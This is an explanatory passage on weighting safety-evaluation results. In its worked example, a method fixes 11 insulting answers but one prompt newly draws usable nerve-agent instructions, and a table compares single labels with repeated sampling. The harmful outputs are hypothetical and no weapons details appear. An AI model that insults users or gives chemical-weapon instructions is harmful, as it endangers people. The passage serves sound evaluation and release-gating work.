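Suppose a safety method again reduces the number of unsafe answers from 40 to 30 out of 200, this time with 11 fixes and one new failure. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.006). The model used to answer the 11 fixed prompts with insults, but in the new failure it gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

If each insult has a weight of 1, the result depends on the weight of the nerve-agent prompt. Judged by the single labels, the method is an improvement if that weight is below 11 and a step backward if it is above. Repeated answers can show whether the failure is new. Suppose the evaluator collects 50 fresh answers from each version to each of the 12 prompts, and assumes that the other 188 did not change. On the 11 fixed prompts, the average failure probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a total improvement of 6.6 instead of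 11. The table shows two possible results for the nerve-agent prompt:

| Weighted change, by weight of the nerve-agent prompt | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | −10 | −1 | +89 |
| Fresh answers: 3 of 50 unsafe before, 2 of 50 after | −6.6 | −6.8 | −8.6 |
| Fresh answers: none of 50 unsafe before, 20 of 50 after | −6.2 | −2.6 | +33.4 |

If 3 answers to this prompt were unsafe before and 2 after, there is no sign that the method made the prompt more dangerous. Both versions give out the instructions about one time in twenty. No developer should accept that, but the flaw needs a separate fix, because blocking the new version would leave users with the old one, which has the same flaw and produces more insults.

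If the count went from 0 to 20, the method has almost certainly broken something. A developer with an absolute requirement on this prompt would hold the release regardless of the average, then test many other requests about chemical weapons to see how far the damage extends.

A very large severity weight is a poor substitute for such a requirement. With a weight of 1,000, the result for 3 and 2 unsafe answers would be −27, and that one prompt would contribute a margin of error of about ±85. The other 199 prompts would hardly affect the outcome, and 50 answers would be far too few to settle it.
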